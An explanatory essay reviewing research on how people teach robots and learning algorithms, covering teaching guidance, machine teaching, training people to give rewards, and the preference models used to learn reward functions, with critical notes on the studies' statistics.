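Practice helps people teach some algorithms. In *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (Göpfert, Kuhl et al., 2021), 800 Mechanical Turk workers taught a program where the coloured regions of a map lay. Each worker clicked eight points on each of 12 maps, and the program updated its predicted borders as they clicked. Without an explanation of either algorithm, half taught a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives every place the colour of the closest clicked point, and half taught a decision tree, which divides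 the map with a series of yes-or-no rules.

People who taught the nearest-neighbour classifier did no better than random clicking on the first map, then improved quickly. With the decision tree, they beat random clicking from the start but didn't clearly improve with practice. People teaching the nearest-neighbour classifier beat random clicking from the second map onwards when the program displayed their earlier clicks, but only from the seventh when it didn't. Göpfert and colleagues suggest that the clicks themselves show how a nearest-neighbour classifier works, but relate less directly to a decision tree's rules. This explanation is still a guess, because the study included only two algorithms.

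### Turning an algorithm into instructions

In a second experiment in 2010, Cakmak and Thomaz found that people taught better when given a specific strategy than when just asked to be efficient. Twenty people taught a virtual Simon the house without instructions, and then an "ice cream", which has a circle on top of a yellow triangle. Before the ice cream, ten of them were asked to use as few examples and questions as possible, and the other ten were given the three-step strategy in plain words. The first ten kept giving much the same mix of good and bad examples. The robot learned faster from the ten who had the strategy. Its average score over the first five examples, where 1 means that it classifies everything correctly, was 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the other group and 0.82 for a perfect lesson.

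Even so, only one of the ten people with the strategy finished the lesson in five examples, and only three ever got the list down to one rule. Seven managed the step with the irrelevant features. People had trouble with the examples that weren't ice creams, because they correctly changed one feature at a time but kept changing the same one. If a teacher has already shown that a pink base is wrong, a green base adds nothing, and she should move on to the shape.

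Cakmak and Thomaz (2014), in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, developed this into a general method called teaching guidance. The designer starts with a procedure that teaches the learner in as few examples as possible and rewrites it in everyday language. For many learners nobody knows such a procedure, so the designer uses a rule of thumb. Cakmak and Thomaz's rule was to show borderline cases, such as things that almost belong to the category but don't. The guidance depends on the learner and the general type of concept, but not on the particular concept, so the designer writes it only once for each learner.

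They tested the method on Mechanical Turk in three domains, with a comparison group that received no guidance:

| What people taught | Participants | Guidance | Result with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of cartoon face | 160 | Step-by-step procedure | Accuracy of 0.82, against 0.39 without guidance |
| Types of cartoon face | 40 | Borderline cases | Better than no guidance, worse than the procedure |
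| Pictures of polar bears | 40 | Borderline cases | More accurate after five examples (p = 0.046), but no real difference by the end |
| The letter alpha, drawn with a mouse | 40 | Borderline cases | Higher final accuracy |

The accuracy figures for the faces were measured at the point when a perfect teacher would have finished. They look low partly because this learner answered "not sure" unless every remaining rule agreed. The 40 people in the second row had no comparison group of their own, so the researchers compared them with people from the first experiment.

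Without guidance, 17 of 80 people gave enough examples to identify the type of face, and one of them used the fewest possible. When given a procedure to follow, 41 of 80 identified it, and 17 of them used the fewest possible. Most of the others didn't realise they had gone wrong, since 57 of the 80 reported no problems. Those who reported trouble following the steps had lost track of which features they had already changed. An interface that stores earlier examples could help, as could a learner that asks its own questions once the teacher has given two good examples. Guidance made more difference when the lesson was long, but people also strayed further from a perfect lesson when the faces had 16 features instead of eight.

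People can also follow the guidance correctly and still choose unhelpful examples. Those who taught the learner about polar bears often picked a certain panda as a borderline case. People see a panda as similar to a polar bear, but the learner compared only the colours in the pictures, and by that measure this panda wasn't close to the border.

These learners were classifiers, which sort things into categories, not reward learners. Cakmak and Thomaz mention a separate experiment in which guidance had similar effects on people teaching an inverse reinforcement learner. They also discuss the alternative of explaining how the learner works and letting people figure out how to teach it. In an earlier study of a recommendation system, people who received more such explanation got the system to match their tastes better. But that took 30 minutes of training and five days of use, while the sessions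 with guidance lasted 10 to 20 minutes in total.

### Machine teaching

The five-example lesson for the house is the solution to a machine teaching problem. Machine teaching starts with a learner and a target that are both known, and looks for the smallest or best set of examples that gets the learner to the target. In general, it is an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

choose the examples D that minimise ρ(θ̃, θ*)

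where θ̃ = A(D) and effort(D) ≤ budget

θ* stands for the target, for instance the numbers that define how a robot should move. A is the learning algorithm, and θ̃ is what it learns from D. The inner problem belongs to the learner, which finds the θ̃ that best fits whatever examples it receives. The outer problem belongs to the teacher, who looks for the examples that bring θ̃ as close as possible to θ*. The function ρ measures the remaining distance, and the budget usually limits the number of examples.

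Anyone who can solve this problem already knows θ*, and could program it into the robot directly. Matthew Howard's group at King's College London instead uses the solution to train human teachers on a skill for which the group knows the best lesson, in the hope that they will then teach other skills well. For this to work, the improvement has to last once the guidance stops (retention) and carry over to a skill that wasn't part of the training (transfer).

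Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, first worked out how to measure good teaching. They describe three common faults. Some demonstrations are simply wrong, some repeat what the robot has already learned, and some situations never get a demonstration at all. The last two happen when the teacher misjudges what the robot can already do. If she underestimates it she repeats herself, and if she overestimates it she stops too soon. The paper defines two measures:

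efficacy = situations the robot can handle / situations it should handle

efficiency = efficacy / number of demonstrations

In one of their experiments, 30 people guided a robot arm through a small maze by hand to teach it to reach the goal from any of 140 starting points. If the robot succeeds from 105 of them after five demonstrations, efficacy is 0.75 (105/140) and efficiency is 0.15 (0.75/5). In two of the three conditions, a screen showed in green and red which starting points already worked, and in one of those two, people also received rules to follow. Across this experiment and another with 36 people, feedback and guidance raised efficiency by about 169% to 180% compared with unguided teaching. However, the efficiency measure favours stopping early. A single demonstration that works from only 28 starting points has an efficiency of 0.2, higher than the 0.15 for the robot that succeeds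 from 105.

### Choosing what to demonstrate

Aoyama and Howard (2021), in *Training Humans to Train Robots Dynamic Motor Skills*, used machine teaching to give people a score. Their 32 participants taught a simulated pendulum, driven by a motor, either to swing steadily or to move quickly to a position without overshooting. The learner had to find two numbers, θ₁ and θ₂, in the formula

torque = θ₁ × sin(angle) + θ₂ × speed

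Two demonstrations are enough to find two unknowns. For each one, the participant chose an angle and a speed, and the system supplied the right torque with some random noise added. The score was

100 × |det Φ|

Φ is a table with one column for each demonstration, containing its sin(angle) and its speed. When both columns have a length of 1, the size of the determinant, |det Φ|, equals the sine of the angle between them. Two demonstrations whose columns are 10 degrees apart score 17, while two at right angles score 100. The reason is similar to why two dots should be far apart when you draw a straight line through them. If the dots are close together, a small error in either one changes the line's direction a lot.

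Participants first taught both skills without help. The guided group then taught the first skill again while seeing the score, and could adjust their choices as often as they liked. Their determinant rose by an average of 0.39, compared with a change of −0.04 in a control group that saw no score (p = 0.009). The robot's errors also seemed to fall, but not significantly (p = 0.062).

In the later tests, without the score, the guided group's determinant on the first skill was only 0.03 above where it had started, so hardly any of the improvement lasted. On the second skill it was 0.35 higher, compared with −0.01 for the control group (p = 0.029). Aoyama and Howard conclude that a single guided session can improve teaching across skills. But this pattern is odd, because the score doesn't depend on the skill being taught. Someone who had learned to choose contrasting demonstrations should have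 scored better on both skills, including the one she had practised. With groups this small, chance could have produced either result.

Unlike the group's later methods, the score can be calculated without θ*, using the learner's formula and the chosen points. A designer could therefore display it while someone teaches a skill that nobody has programmed.

### Choosing the right action

Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, divided the work the other way round. The system chose the situations, and the person showed what the robot should do in each by giving an action with a direction and a size. The paper derives a limit on how far the learned skill can be from the target:

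error in the learned skill ≤ sensitivity × distance between the actions given and the right ones

The sensitivity depends only on which situations the lesson covers. When those situations are fixed, a teacher can reduce this limit only by giving better actions. The training therefore showed the guided group an arrow for the correct action beside their own after each demonstration.

Each of the two experiments had 32 participants with no professional experience of robotics. The first used a simulated arm controlled by force, and the second used a small real arm controlled by position. Participants taught the arm to reach a point and then to reach a line, both without guidance. They then taught the first skill eight more times, with or without the arrows depending on their group, and repeated both original tests.

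| Reduction in the guided group's error | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| First skill, eighth episode, arrows still shown | 69.40% | 88.26% |
| First skill, arrows removed | 51.47% | about 76% |
| Second skill, no arrows at any point | 50.03% | 77.34% |

The paper gives no percentage for retention on the real arm, so the 76% is calculated from its other figures. Its headline improvement of 78.83% is the average of 69.40% and 88.26%, both from people who could still see the right answers for each demonstration they had just given. The figures without arrows are a better measure of what people had learned. They are lower but still substantial, while the control groups improved little or not at all. Unlike the pendulum study, this one found both retention and transfer, perhaps because people had eight rounds of practice instead of one. The situations changed from phase to phase, so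 participants couldn't memorise the answers.

But the second skill was very similar to the first. On the real arm, the right action covers a fifth of the remaining distance to the point for the first skill and to the line for the second. Untrained people usually pointed towards the target but made their actions too large. When the robot performed badly, most people in the control group kept adjusting the direction but not the size. A person who has learned from the arrows to move a fifth of the way can use the same fraction for the line. If the second skill had required half the distance, the training might have made people worse at teaching it.

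### Training people to give rewards

*Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025) applied the idea to rewards. Twenty people, ten of them with guidance, rated the small arm's moves to teach it to reach a point or a line. A screen showed the arm's position and an arrow for the move it would make, and the participant set the reward with a slider. Each lesson had eight rewards.

The learner used least-squares policy iteration, a method that estimates the long-term value of each move and then improves the robot's behaviour. Here it worked as follows:

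1. The learner writes the long-term value of a move, Q, as a weighted sum of eight quantities, such as the squares and products of the arm's coordinates and those of its move. It has to find the eight weights.
2. Each reward provides one equation: Q(this move) = reward + γ × Q(the next move). Here γ is the discount factor. Eight rewards give eight equations, just enough to find the weights.
3. The learner works out which move has the highest Q in each position, recalculates the weights on the assumption that the robot will make those moves, and repeats this until the weights stop changing.

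The learner takes every number on the slider at face value. In effect, its teacher model is a person who knows the reward function and reports its value for each move exactly. For the task of reaching a point, with distances in millimetres, that function is

reward = −0.01 × (distance to the target before the move)² − 0.01 × (length of the move)²

Suppose the arm is 70 mm from the target and makes a 70 mm move onto it. The reward is −0.01 × 4,900 − 0.01 × 4,900 = −98, close to the bottom of the scale. Standing still would have earned −49. The formula penalises large moves because they can damage the robot and make its path less smooth. It measures the distance before the move, so the benefit of arriving appears only in later rewards, as the table shows for an arm that starts 70 mm away. The totals ignore discounting.

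| What the arm does | Reward for the first move | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stands still | −49 | Falls without limit |
| Jumps 70 mm to the target | −98 | −98 |
| Moves 35 mm twice | −61.25 | −85.75 |
| Moves 43 mm, then makes ever smaller moves | −67.7 | −79.3 |

The best plan begins with a move that scores worse than standing still, so a teacher has to unlearn the habit of judging a move by what it achieves. If she gives the 70 mm jump a high reward because it reaches the target, that benefit is counted twice, because the learner adds it in the second step. She also has to ignore direction. From 35 mm away, a 35 mm move earns −24.5 whether it lands on the target or takes the arm twice as far from it. People in Ho's and Loftin's experiments used rewards very differently, mostly to mark an action as right or wrong.

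The training introduced the formula in five stages, with eight moves in each. People in the guided group saw a blue bar showing the correct reward beside a red bar showing their own. The control group rated the same moves without the blue bar.

1. The arm starts at different points, all equally far from the target, and makes moves of equal length towards it. All the rewards should be the same.
2. Only the direction of the move changes, and the reward still stays the same.
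3. The distance from the target grows while the move stays the same, so the reward falls.
4. The arm starts as far away as possible and its moves get longer. The last one reaches the target and earns the lowest reward of all, about −100.
5. The moves are random, and people have to combine what they have learned.

Participants taught both skills before the training and again afterwards, without the blue bar. All the improvements in this study therefore come from unguided teaching, unlike Zhu's headline figure. For the guided group they were:

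| Reduction in error | Trained skill (a point) | New skill (a line) |
|---|---|---|
| In the rewards people gave | 83% | 64% |
| In the path the robot took | 89% (p = 0.013) | 70% (p = 0.27) |

The control group didn't improve significantly on any measure. On the trained skill, the taught group gave better rewards and the robot learned better behaviour from them. On the new skill, only the improvement in the rewards was significant. The 70% improvement in the robot's path, which appears in the paper's abstract as evidence of transfer, could easily be due to chance.

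Sun and colleagues suggest that the new task made the robot's performance hard to measure, because several ways of behaving earn the same total reward. That could explain the result for the path, since the arm can reach the line at a different point from the reference path without losing reward. It is a less convincing explanation for why the improvement in total reward wasn't significant either (p = 0.16), since equally good behaviours should earn the same total. Another possible reason is that machine teaching favours the shortest lesson, which here meant eight rewards for eight weights, the minimum. With more rewards, some of the teacher's errors would cancel out, but with exactly eight, every error affects the result.

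The evidence for the better rewards is also weaker than it looks. The paper reports p = 9.78 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the trained skill, from a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the changes between two sets of paired results. With ten people, the smallest p-value this test can produce is 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002, even if all ten improve. The researchers probably pooled the individual rewards, which would give 80 pairs. But eight rewards from the same person aren't independent, so the test overstates the certainty. The same applies to the p-value for the new skill, 4.73 × 10⁻⁹. The improvements may well be real, since they are large and the control group showed nothing similar, but the paper reports only before-and-after tests within each group, not a direct comparison between them.

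To test whether teaching with rewards is worth the effort, Sun and colleagues trained ten more people to demonstrate the right moves, using Zhu's method. The better approach depended on how long the robot had to run. On the trained skill, demonstrations gave a more accurate path for runs of up to about 2.8 seconds, and rewards did better in longer ones. On the new skill, rewards already did better after 0.7 seconds. Rewards may therefore suit tasks in which the robot has to stay on course for some time, though each group again had only ten people.

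### What the training needs to know

Training is meant to change how people express a goal, not the goal itself, but the reward training makes the two hard to separate. The researchers chose to penalize large moves, and the blue bar taught people to apply that penalty. A participant who preferred a fast robot to a smooth one would have seen her rewards marked as errors. This does no harm in the experiment, since everyone was supposed to teach the same skill. In someone's home, the same training could replace the user's preference with the designer's.

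The blue bar also requires a task whose true reward function is known, since it has to display the correct number. The same is true of Zhu's arrows, which require the right action. If the designer knows the reward function, she can give it to the robot directly, so trained teachers are useful only if their training transfers to tasks where she doesn't. The test of transfer in this study was fairly easy, because the new reward function had the same form and the same two weights of 0.01, with the distance to a line in place of the distance to a point. A teacher who had memorised the formula for the first task could apply it to the second almost unchanged, but she would be confidently wrong in a task where large moves were harmless or the direction mattered.

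Nobody could easily detect this from her rewards, because there would be no correct rewards to compare them with. Robots that offer guidance while they learn can show a teacher what they have learned from her so far, but she still has to judge whether it is what she wanted. Her best evidence would be the robot's behaviour, which did not improve significantly on the new skill.

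## Changing the preference model or changing how people state preferences

A teacher can compare two stretches of behaviour, called segments, without learning a formula or a scale. She watches both and picks the one she prefers. But the learner still needs a preference model, which is a teacher model for comparisons and includes an assumption about what she was judging. She may have compared what happened during the segments, where each one led, or how sensible the decisions were.

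### Three things a person might compare

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 point per coin and gains 50 points for reaching its goal, which ends the game. It starts six moves from the goal, with no coins on the shortest route. In segment A, the van makes three moves, collects two coins and ends up seven moves from the goal. In segment B, it makes three moves straight towards the goal.

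The most common preference model assumes that people compare partial return:

partial return = sum of the rewards during the segment

A has a partial return of −3 + 2 = −1, and B has −3. This measure ignores where the van ends up. To include that, the learner needs V*(s), the total reward the van can expect from situation s onwards if it always makes the best move. In this example V* is 50 minus the number of moves left, so it is 44 at the start, 43 at the end of A and 47 at the end of B. A second preference model uses

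change in expected return = partial return + V*(end) − V*(start)

This is −1 + 43 − 44 = −2 for A and −3 + 47 − 44 = 0 for B. The third model uses regret:

regret = sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the moves in the segment

Q*(s, a) is the total reward the van can expect if it takes action a in situation s and makes the best moves afterwards. Regret therefore measures how much the van's decisions reduce the total reward it can expect, and is 2 for A and 0 for B. COACH uses a similar difference between two values, but compares an action with the learner's current behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour.

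For two segments, the Boltzmann rule becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A))

Depending on the model, the score is the partial return, the change in expected return, or the negative of the regret. Under partial return, A is 2 points ahead, so the teacher picks A with probability 0.88. Under either of the other models, B is 2 points ahead, so she picks B with the same probability.

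When every action has only one possible result, the change in expected return is regret with the sign reversed. The two measures differ when results depend on chance. Suppose a player can accept 0 points or take a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 points on average, so it is the better decision.

| | Partial return | Change in expected return | Regret |
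|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles and wins | 11 | 10.5 | 0 |
| Plays safe | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gambles and loses | −10 | −10.5 | 0 |

Someone who judges by regret approves of the gamble even when it loses. If the prize drops to 9 points, playing safe becomes the better decision, and she changes her answers. Someone who judges by partial return and never makes a mistake gives the same answers as before, because winning still beats playing safe and playing safe still beats losing. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of gamble to prove that a learner can't always find the best behaviour from such answers, however many it gets. The frequency of a teacher's mistakes can reveal the size of the prize, but only if she makes them at exactly the rates the Boltzmann rule predicts. If the teacher judges by regret, unlimited answers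 about every possible pair are enough to identify the best behaviour, whether or not she makes mistakes.

### Giving the learner a better preference model

Knox and colleagues then tested which model describes people better. They recruited 143 people on Mechanical Turk and taught them a van game on a 10-by-10 grid, with the points presented as dollars. Besides the coins and the goal, the game had brick roads, where each move lost 2 points, roadblocks, which took away an extra point, and sheep, which took away 50 points and ended the game. Each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long. The researchers removed 58 people who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one, which left 50 people and 1,812 answers.

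They gave each model the true point values and measured its loss, the average of −ln(probability the model assigned to the person's answer). A lower loss means better predictions. The last column converts the loss back into a typical probability.

| Preference model | Loss | Typical probability of the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
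| Fitted mixture | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts people's answers better than partial return does, though neither predicts them very well. The researchers chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap could be smaller for ordinary pairs. The fitted mixture gives separate weights to partial return, V*(end) and V*(start). Under the regret model, these would be 1, 1 and −1, but the weights that best fitted people's answers were 1, 0.94 and −0.53. People therefore cared about where the van ended up almost as much as about what happened on the way, but they only partly allowed for one segment starting from a better position.

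Knox and colleagues also used the answers to learn reward functions, because a model that predicts answers better doesn't necessarily infer rewards better, as Milli and Dragan's example showed. Both models led to near-optimal driving with about 180 answers or more, but the regret model did so more often with 18 to 90 answers.

The partial-return model needed extra data to do this well. With only the 1,437 answers from the first round, it scored −12.7 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1. The regret model scored 0.999. The partial-return model struggled because adding the same number to every reward doesn't change its predictions when the segments are the same length. If every move earned 1 point instead of costing 1, segments A and B would both gain 6 points, and A would still be 2 points ahead. But a van that earns points by moving should drive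 around forever without reaching the goal. To rule this out, the researchers collected a second round of answers that included segments ending early. A segment that stops after one move gains only 2 points from the same change, so comparing it with a longer segment can show whether moves cost points or earn them.

The regret model is harder to compute because V* depends on the reward function, which the learner is trying to find. The learner therefore has to work out the best behaviour again each time it revises its guess. Knox and colleagues approximated this step by calculating 70 ways of driving in advance, for a reward function with only six unknown weights, but learning was still slower than with partial return. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to a later method, contrastive preference learning, which uses the regret model to learn behaviour directly, without calculating V* for each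 new guess.

The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, and it may be more sensitive to a mismatch between the model the learner assumes and the way people actually answer. In simulations on 100 random maps, Knox and colleagues generated answers with one model and had the learner interpret them with the other. The learner did worse when it assumed regret but the answers were based on partial return than in the reverse case.

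*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the second kind of mismatch. When people judge by regret and the learner assumes partial return, it learns Q*(s, a) − V*(s) as the reward for a move, which is how much worse that move is than the best one. In the van example, a move towards the goal would get 0 and a move away from it −2, or −1 if it collected a coin. A van that always picks the move with the highest number will still drive to the goal, even though these numbers aren't the game's rewards and the learner assumed the wrong preference model.

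### Getting people to follow the model

Knox and colleagues suggested that designers could also encourage people to judge by regret, or by whichever model the algorithm assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tested this in a 2025 paper, revised in 2026. They used the same van game and again taught everyone the points. In each experiment, they randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group they tried to move towards a particular preference model.

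In the first experiment, one group saw the partial return beside each segment while making their choices, and another saw the regret, labeled "opportunity cost". Nobody told them to use these numbers. Like the blue bar in the reward training, this display requires a known reward function, so the experiment tested only whether people could be influenced at all.

The second experiment taught people to work out the number themselves. For partial return, which the lesson called the "score so far", the training went as follows:

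1. Participants calculated the score for three segments and received feedback.
2. They compared six pairs without any guidance.
3. They read the rule and a worked example, then compared six more pairs with feedback on each choice.
4. They learned what to avoid, such as choosing a path because the van might score more later, and compared another six pairs with feedback.

The group trained on regret followed the same steps with the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus V*(end). They could ignore V*(start) because both segments in a pair began in the same place. Each person then compared 50 new pairs without feedback. The two trained groups answered questions that named their rule, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the training and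 the question's wording.

A follow-up tested whether the training carried over to a new game. Participants had the same training with the van, then learned a game about a spaceship, with different points, and compared segments from it.

The remaining two experiments changed only the question. The control group again chose the path they preferred. To encourage people to judge by partial return, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" For regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" They repeated the regret question in a version of the van game with tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random. Since luck now mattered, they could also target the change in expected return separately by asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

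The table shows how often people chose the segment preferred under the target model, and how the learner's behaviour compared with the control group's when the learner assumed that model.

| Intervention | Target model | People (target group, control group) | Matching answers, control → target group | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
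| Showing the number | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
| New question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
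| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |
| New question, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10, 10 | 67.8% → 69.4% | Better |
| New question, with tunnels | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

The control groups show how much a designer could gain by changing only the learner. In the training experiment, untrained people's answers matched partial return 53.7% of the time and regret 68.8%, so switching to the regret model would have improved the match by 15 percentage points. Training people to use partial return improved it by 22 points, and changing the question improved it by about 10. In the new game, switching models would have gained 13 points, while training gained 26. Training therefore improved the match more than switching models would have, at least for partial return, but the learner didn't always benefit.

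### Where the interventions failed

People trained to use partial return gave answers that matched the model much better, yet a learner that assumed partial return did worse with those answers than with the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the problem of adding a constant to every reward. Only 72 of the 500 pairs in the experiment included a segment that ended early. Adding 50 artificial answers about pairs in which only one segment reached the goal improved the learner's performance with every group's data.

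This explains why the partial-return learner did poorly, but not fully why training made it worse, because the control group had compared the same 500 pairs. The finding about mistaking advantage for reward suggests a reason. Untrained people tended to judge by regret, and a partial-return learner can do well with such answers by accident. Training people to use partial return would have removed that benefit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the partial-return learner's success with people trained on regret, but they haven't tested it. Their conclusion that all the training led to better reward functions conflicts with their own summary of the results.

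Regret training didn't carry over to the spaceship game. The researchers suspect that people were tired after learning two games and a harder rule. On a 7-point scale, the group trained on regret rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4, while the group trained on partial return rated it at 1.2. The regret group also rated their ability to do the calculation lower, at 4.6 versus 6.0. Both differences were significant, but 2.4 is near the "very easy" end of the scale, so tiredness may not be the whole explanation. The researchers also note that untrained people already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement. They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculating it.

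Asking about "better decision-making" had no significant effect in either version of the van game. In the version with tunnels, asking which path people would "prefer to start with" was meant to move them towards the change in expected return. It didn't do so significantly, but it did significantly move them towards regret. The researchers had proposed and voted on the wordings for the original van game, and this result shows that designers can be wrong about what a question will do.

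### Hundreds of answers from ten people

Most of these results rest on statistical tests that treat every answer as independent, although each person gave dozens. The first experiment used a Mann–Whitney test to compare the groups. With one result per person, its U statistic could be at most 39 × 42 = 1,638 for the partial-return group, but the paper reports 1,418,607. The training experiment used a Wilcoxon test. With ten matched pairs of people, its W statistic could be at most 55, but the paper reports 6,366 for partial return and 12,083 for regret.

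Pooling probably overstated the certainty of the results in the reward-training study. Each group saw the same pairs of segments, which rules out differences in difficulty, but the groups consisted of different people. Suppose that people in the same group typically differ from its average by about 10 percentage points. Two groups of ten would then have to differ by about 9 points for the result to be statistically significant. The 22- and 26-point gains from partial-return training would easily be significant, the 10-point gain from the partial-return question would be borderline, and the 7-point gain from regret training would not be significant.

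Some of the reported figures are also hard to reconcile. For the rise from 60.0% to 86.3% in the spaceship game, an appendix reports p = 0.049 from a test on the counts of correct and incorrect answers. With nearly 500 answers in each group, that test should give a far smaller value, so the percentages are a better guide to the effects than the p-values.

The evidence about learned behaviour is weaker still. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged it by comparing graphs, without a statistical test. They divided each group's answers into training sets in ten random ways, but this doesn't show what would happen with other people, because it reuses the same people's answers. The learner also did better with the groups encouraged to use regret in the spaceship game and in the van game without tunnels, even though their answers didn't match regret any more often than the control group's. Something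 other than the intended change must have helped, possibly chance.

Another problem with the first experiment is that the two groups judged different mixes of pairs. To help the partial-return model, the researchers added a second round of pairs in which one segment ended early, with 25 new people in the partial-return group but only eight in the control group. These pairs made up about 46% of the partial-return group's answers and 21% of the control group's. The researchers sampled equal numbers of answers from each group but don't report balancing the types of pair. The better behaviour learned from the partial-return group could therefore be partly due to the added pairs rather than the numbers on the screen.

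### Whether training changes the goal

Because the researchers gave every participant the goal, these experiments measure how well people express an assigned goal rather than their own values. This design, which Knox and colleagues describe as common, also let the researchers exclude people whose answers didn't fit the goal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed 19 of 49 people from the original training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first experiment on wording, for failing a test of the rules or preferring the worst outcome. In ordinary use, an answer that looks like a misunderstanding may come from someone who wants something unusual.

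The objection that training may change people's goals applies here too. Someone who practises ignoring where a robot's behaviour leads might start to care less about it, or might decide that the designer knows better than she does what the robot should do. The risk is probably greater with the training than with a new question, because the training repeatedly told people that one way of judging was correct.

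Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they don't seek to alter anyone's reward function, but they didn't measure whether people's own goals stayed the same. Holding the points fixed doesn't settle this either, because nobody had a personal stake in how the van's behavior should be scored.

The researchers respond in more detail to a related concern, that the interventions might simply have taught people the points better. If so, they argue, one group's answers should fit both preference models best. In their three original experiments, each model instead best fitted the answers of the group encouraged to use it. The argument works less well for the later experiment with tunnels, where answers to the "prefer to start with" question had the lowest loss under both the regret model and the change-in-expected-return model. By the researchers' own reasoning, that group may just have understood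 the game better, although the two models are also similar enough that answers fitting one will often fit the other.

A survey in the first training experiment offers some indirect evidence about the objection. Participants rated how often they had agreed with the rule they learned, from 1 for "always disagreed" to 7 for "always agreed". The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return. Yet both groups followed their rule in about 75% of their answers, so some people seem to have applied partial return without being persuaded it was the right way to judge. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests the training changed their answers more than their opinions. But the survey had ten people in each group, came straight after a single session, and had no earlier measurement for comparison.

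A direct test of the objection would have to start with something people already care about, such as how fast a robot should move around their home. Researchers could ask about it before the training and again some weeks later, in words that favour neither preference model. A control group that received no training would show how much people's views shift anyway.

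## Changing teacher and learner together

A designer can tell people how the learner will interpret their signals and also program it to interpret them that way. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, tried this with silence, which SABL interprets according to each teacher's habits. They varied both the instructions to teachers and how the learner interpreted silence, so their results give some idea of whether either change is enough alone.

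### Instructions about silence

Their learner played Pac-Man, a game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids a ghost. It used policy shaping, the method behind Griffith and colleagues' Advise, which combines the teacher's judgements with what the learner finds out from the game's own score:

1. For each action in each situation, the learner counts the praises, subtracts the criticisms and calls the result Δ. The probability that the action is good is C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), where C is the probability that any one response is correct. The researchers set C to 0.7.
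2. Separately, Q-learning estimates the long-term score of each action, and the Boltzmann rule turns these estimates into probabilities.
3. The learner multiplies the two probabilities for each action and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Praising an action once gives it a probability of 0.7 in the first step, praising it twice gives 0.84, criticising it once gives 0.3, and not responding leaves it at 0.5. Suppose Q-learning favours left over right by 60% to 40%, and the teacher has praised right twice. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for left and 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.34 for right, so the learner now slightly favours right. In the experiment, however, a ten-point gap between two estimates, the value of one pellet, makes the second step favour the action with the higher estimate by nearly 800 to 1. Feedback therefore matters mostly in the early games. Q-learning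 always mastered these mazes eventually, so the researchers judged each set of feedback by the learner's average score over its first 1,000 games.

The 26 volunteers, recruited on a university campus, watched recorded games and pressed one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". Because everyone judged the same recordings, differences in the learner's score came from the feedback. The volunteers stayed silent after about 30% of actions. After two recordings with neutral instructions, 13 people were told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and to press "correct" only when sure it had taken the best action. The other 13 were told that silence would mean it could have done better, and to press "bad" only for serious mistakes. Both groups then judged mirror images of the same recordings.

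The table shows the learner's average scores before the researchers changed the algorithm to interpret the teacher's silence. The simulated teacher knew one winning strategy and criticised every departure from it.

| Source of feedback | First maze | Second maze |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People, neutral instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
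| People told that silence means "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

People taught better than the simulated teacher, probably because they accepted more than one way of winning. Neither new instruction improved on the neutral one, and telling people that silence meant "no mistake" removed most of their contribution in the second maze. They may have praised less, as the instruction encouraged, while the learner still learned nothing from their silence.

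Changing the learner to treat silence as "good" raised the score in both mazes when the feedback came from people given the neutral instructions. The paper plots the combinations of instruction and interpretation as learning curves, without average scores. Treating silence as "good" worked better than treating it as "bad" whichever instruction people had followed, including when the researchers had told them that silence would mean "could do better".

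The quality of the recorded play could also explain this result, which looks like evidence that people mean silence as approval. The experimenters had played the games themselves, reasonably well. When Cederborg and colleagues labelled every recorded action "good", without any teacher, the learner did significantly better than when they labelled every action "bad". Treating silence as approval therefore helped partly because it led the learner to copy decent play. It might have done harm if the recorded player had been clumsy. Everyone also had the neutral instructions first, so tiredness could account for some of the drop afterwards.

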